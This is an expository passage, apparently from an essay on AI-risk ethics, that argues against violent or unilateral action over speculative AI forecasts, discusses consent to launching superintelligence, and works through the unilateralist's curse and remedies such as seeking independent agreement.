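Some philosophers allow exceptions to moral rules against harm when enough lives are at stake. If the exception depends on expected value, astronomical stakes could justify almost anything. Anyone who allows exceptions therefore has to require near certainty that the act would work and that nothing less harmful would work. A speculative forecast about AI can't meet that requirement.

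A rule that permits violence whenever someone's calculation supports it would also permit violence by people on the other side. Someone who believed that each day of delay leads to 170,000 deaths could use the rule to justify attacking people who campaign for a pause.

Similar objections apply to building superintelligence. The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison can refuse the risky operation, but most people have no say in whether a company launches superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few company or political leaders will probably decide, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks. In their model, a leader with logarithmic utility would accept a 45% risk, while someone with a risk aversion of 1.5 would reject a risk of just 0.3%.

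Average life expectancy can also hide how a policy affects individuals. Bostrom says we could interpret p as the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill nine people in ten and give everyone else 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 140, but hardly anyone would find the launch acceptable for that reason.

But requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because it would rule out almost every powerful technology. A ban on AI also makes a decision for people who are dying now and would rather take the risk. The lack of consent is a better argument for letting accountable public institutions decide than for either launching or banning AI.

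### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people with good intentions can cause harm if any one of them can act alone. Suppose 1,000 people are each considering an act that would be harmful, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that nobody makes the mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so at least one person will almost certainly want to go ahead, and on average ten will. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

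The curse applies to AI developers as well as to their opponents. If several companies could each release a superintelligence, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, even if all the others judge the danger correctly.

One remedy is to act only if other people agree. If each of the 1,000 people had to persuade one other person, chosen at random and equally reliable, the chance that anyone would go ahead would fall to 9.5%. With two other people, it would fall to 0.1%. But the other people need to have reached their views independently. If each person instead asked one friend who had a 50% chance of sharing their mistake, the chance that anyone would go ahead would still be 99.3%.

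Another remedy is to treat other people's reluctance as evidence. Suppose 60% of people would recognise a good act as good, and only 1% would mistake a harmful act for a good one. Your favourable judgment then multiplies the odds that the act is good by 60. Each person who independently disagrees multiplies them by about 0.4, so five people who disagree are enough to outweigh your judgment. If hundreds of well-informed people share your fears about AI and none of them thinks a drastic act would help, you are probably wrong to think it would.

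These remedies have a drawback, because dissenters are sometimes right. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch understood the danger better than the managers who overruled them. If only one person in 100 can see that an act is good, a majority will almost always block it. Requiring unanimous agreement is even more restrictive. If 100 governments each have an independent 1% chance of rejecting a good treaty on AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

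People can reduce this downside by deferring to others most when an act would be harmful and hard to reverse. A worried employee can refuse to work on a project, resign, publish an argument or report a danger to a regulator without first convincing most colleagues. Other people can then examine the evidence and correct any mistakes. People need to be more careful with information that could be dangerous, such as a method for disabling an AI system's safeguards, because nobody can take it back once it is public.
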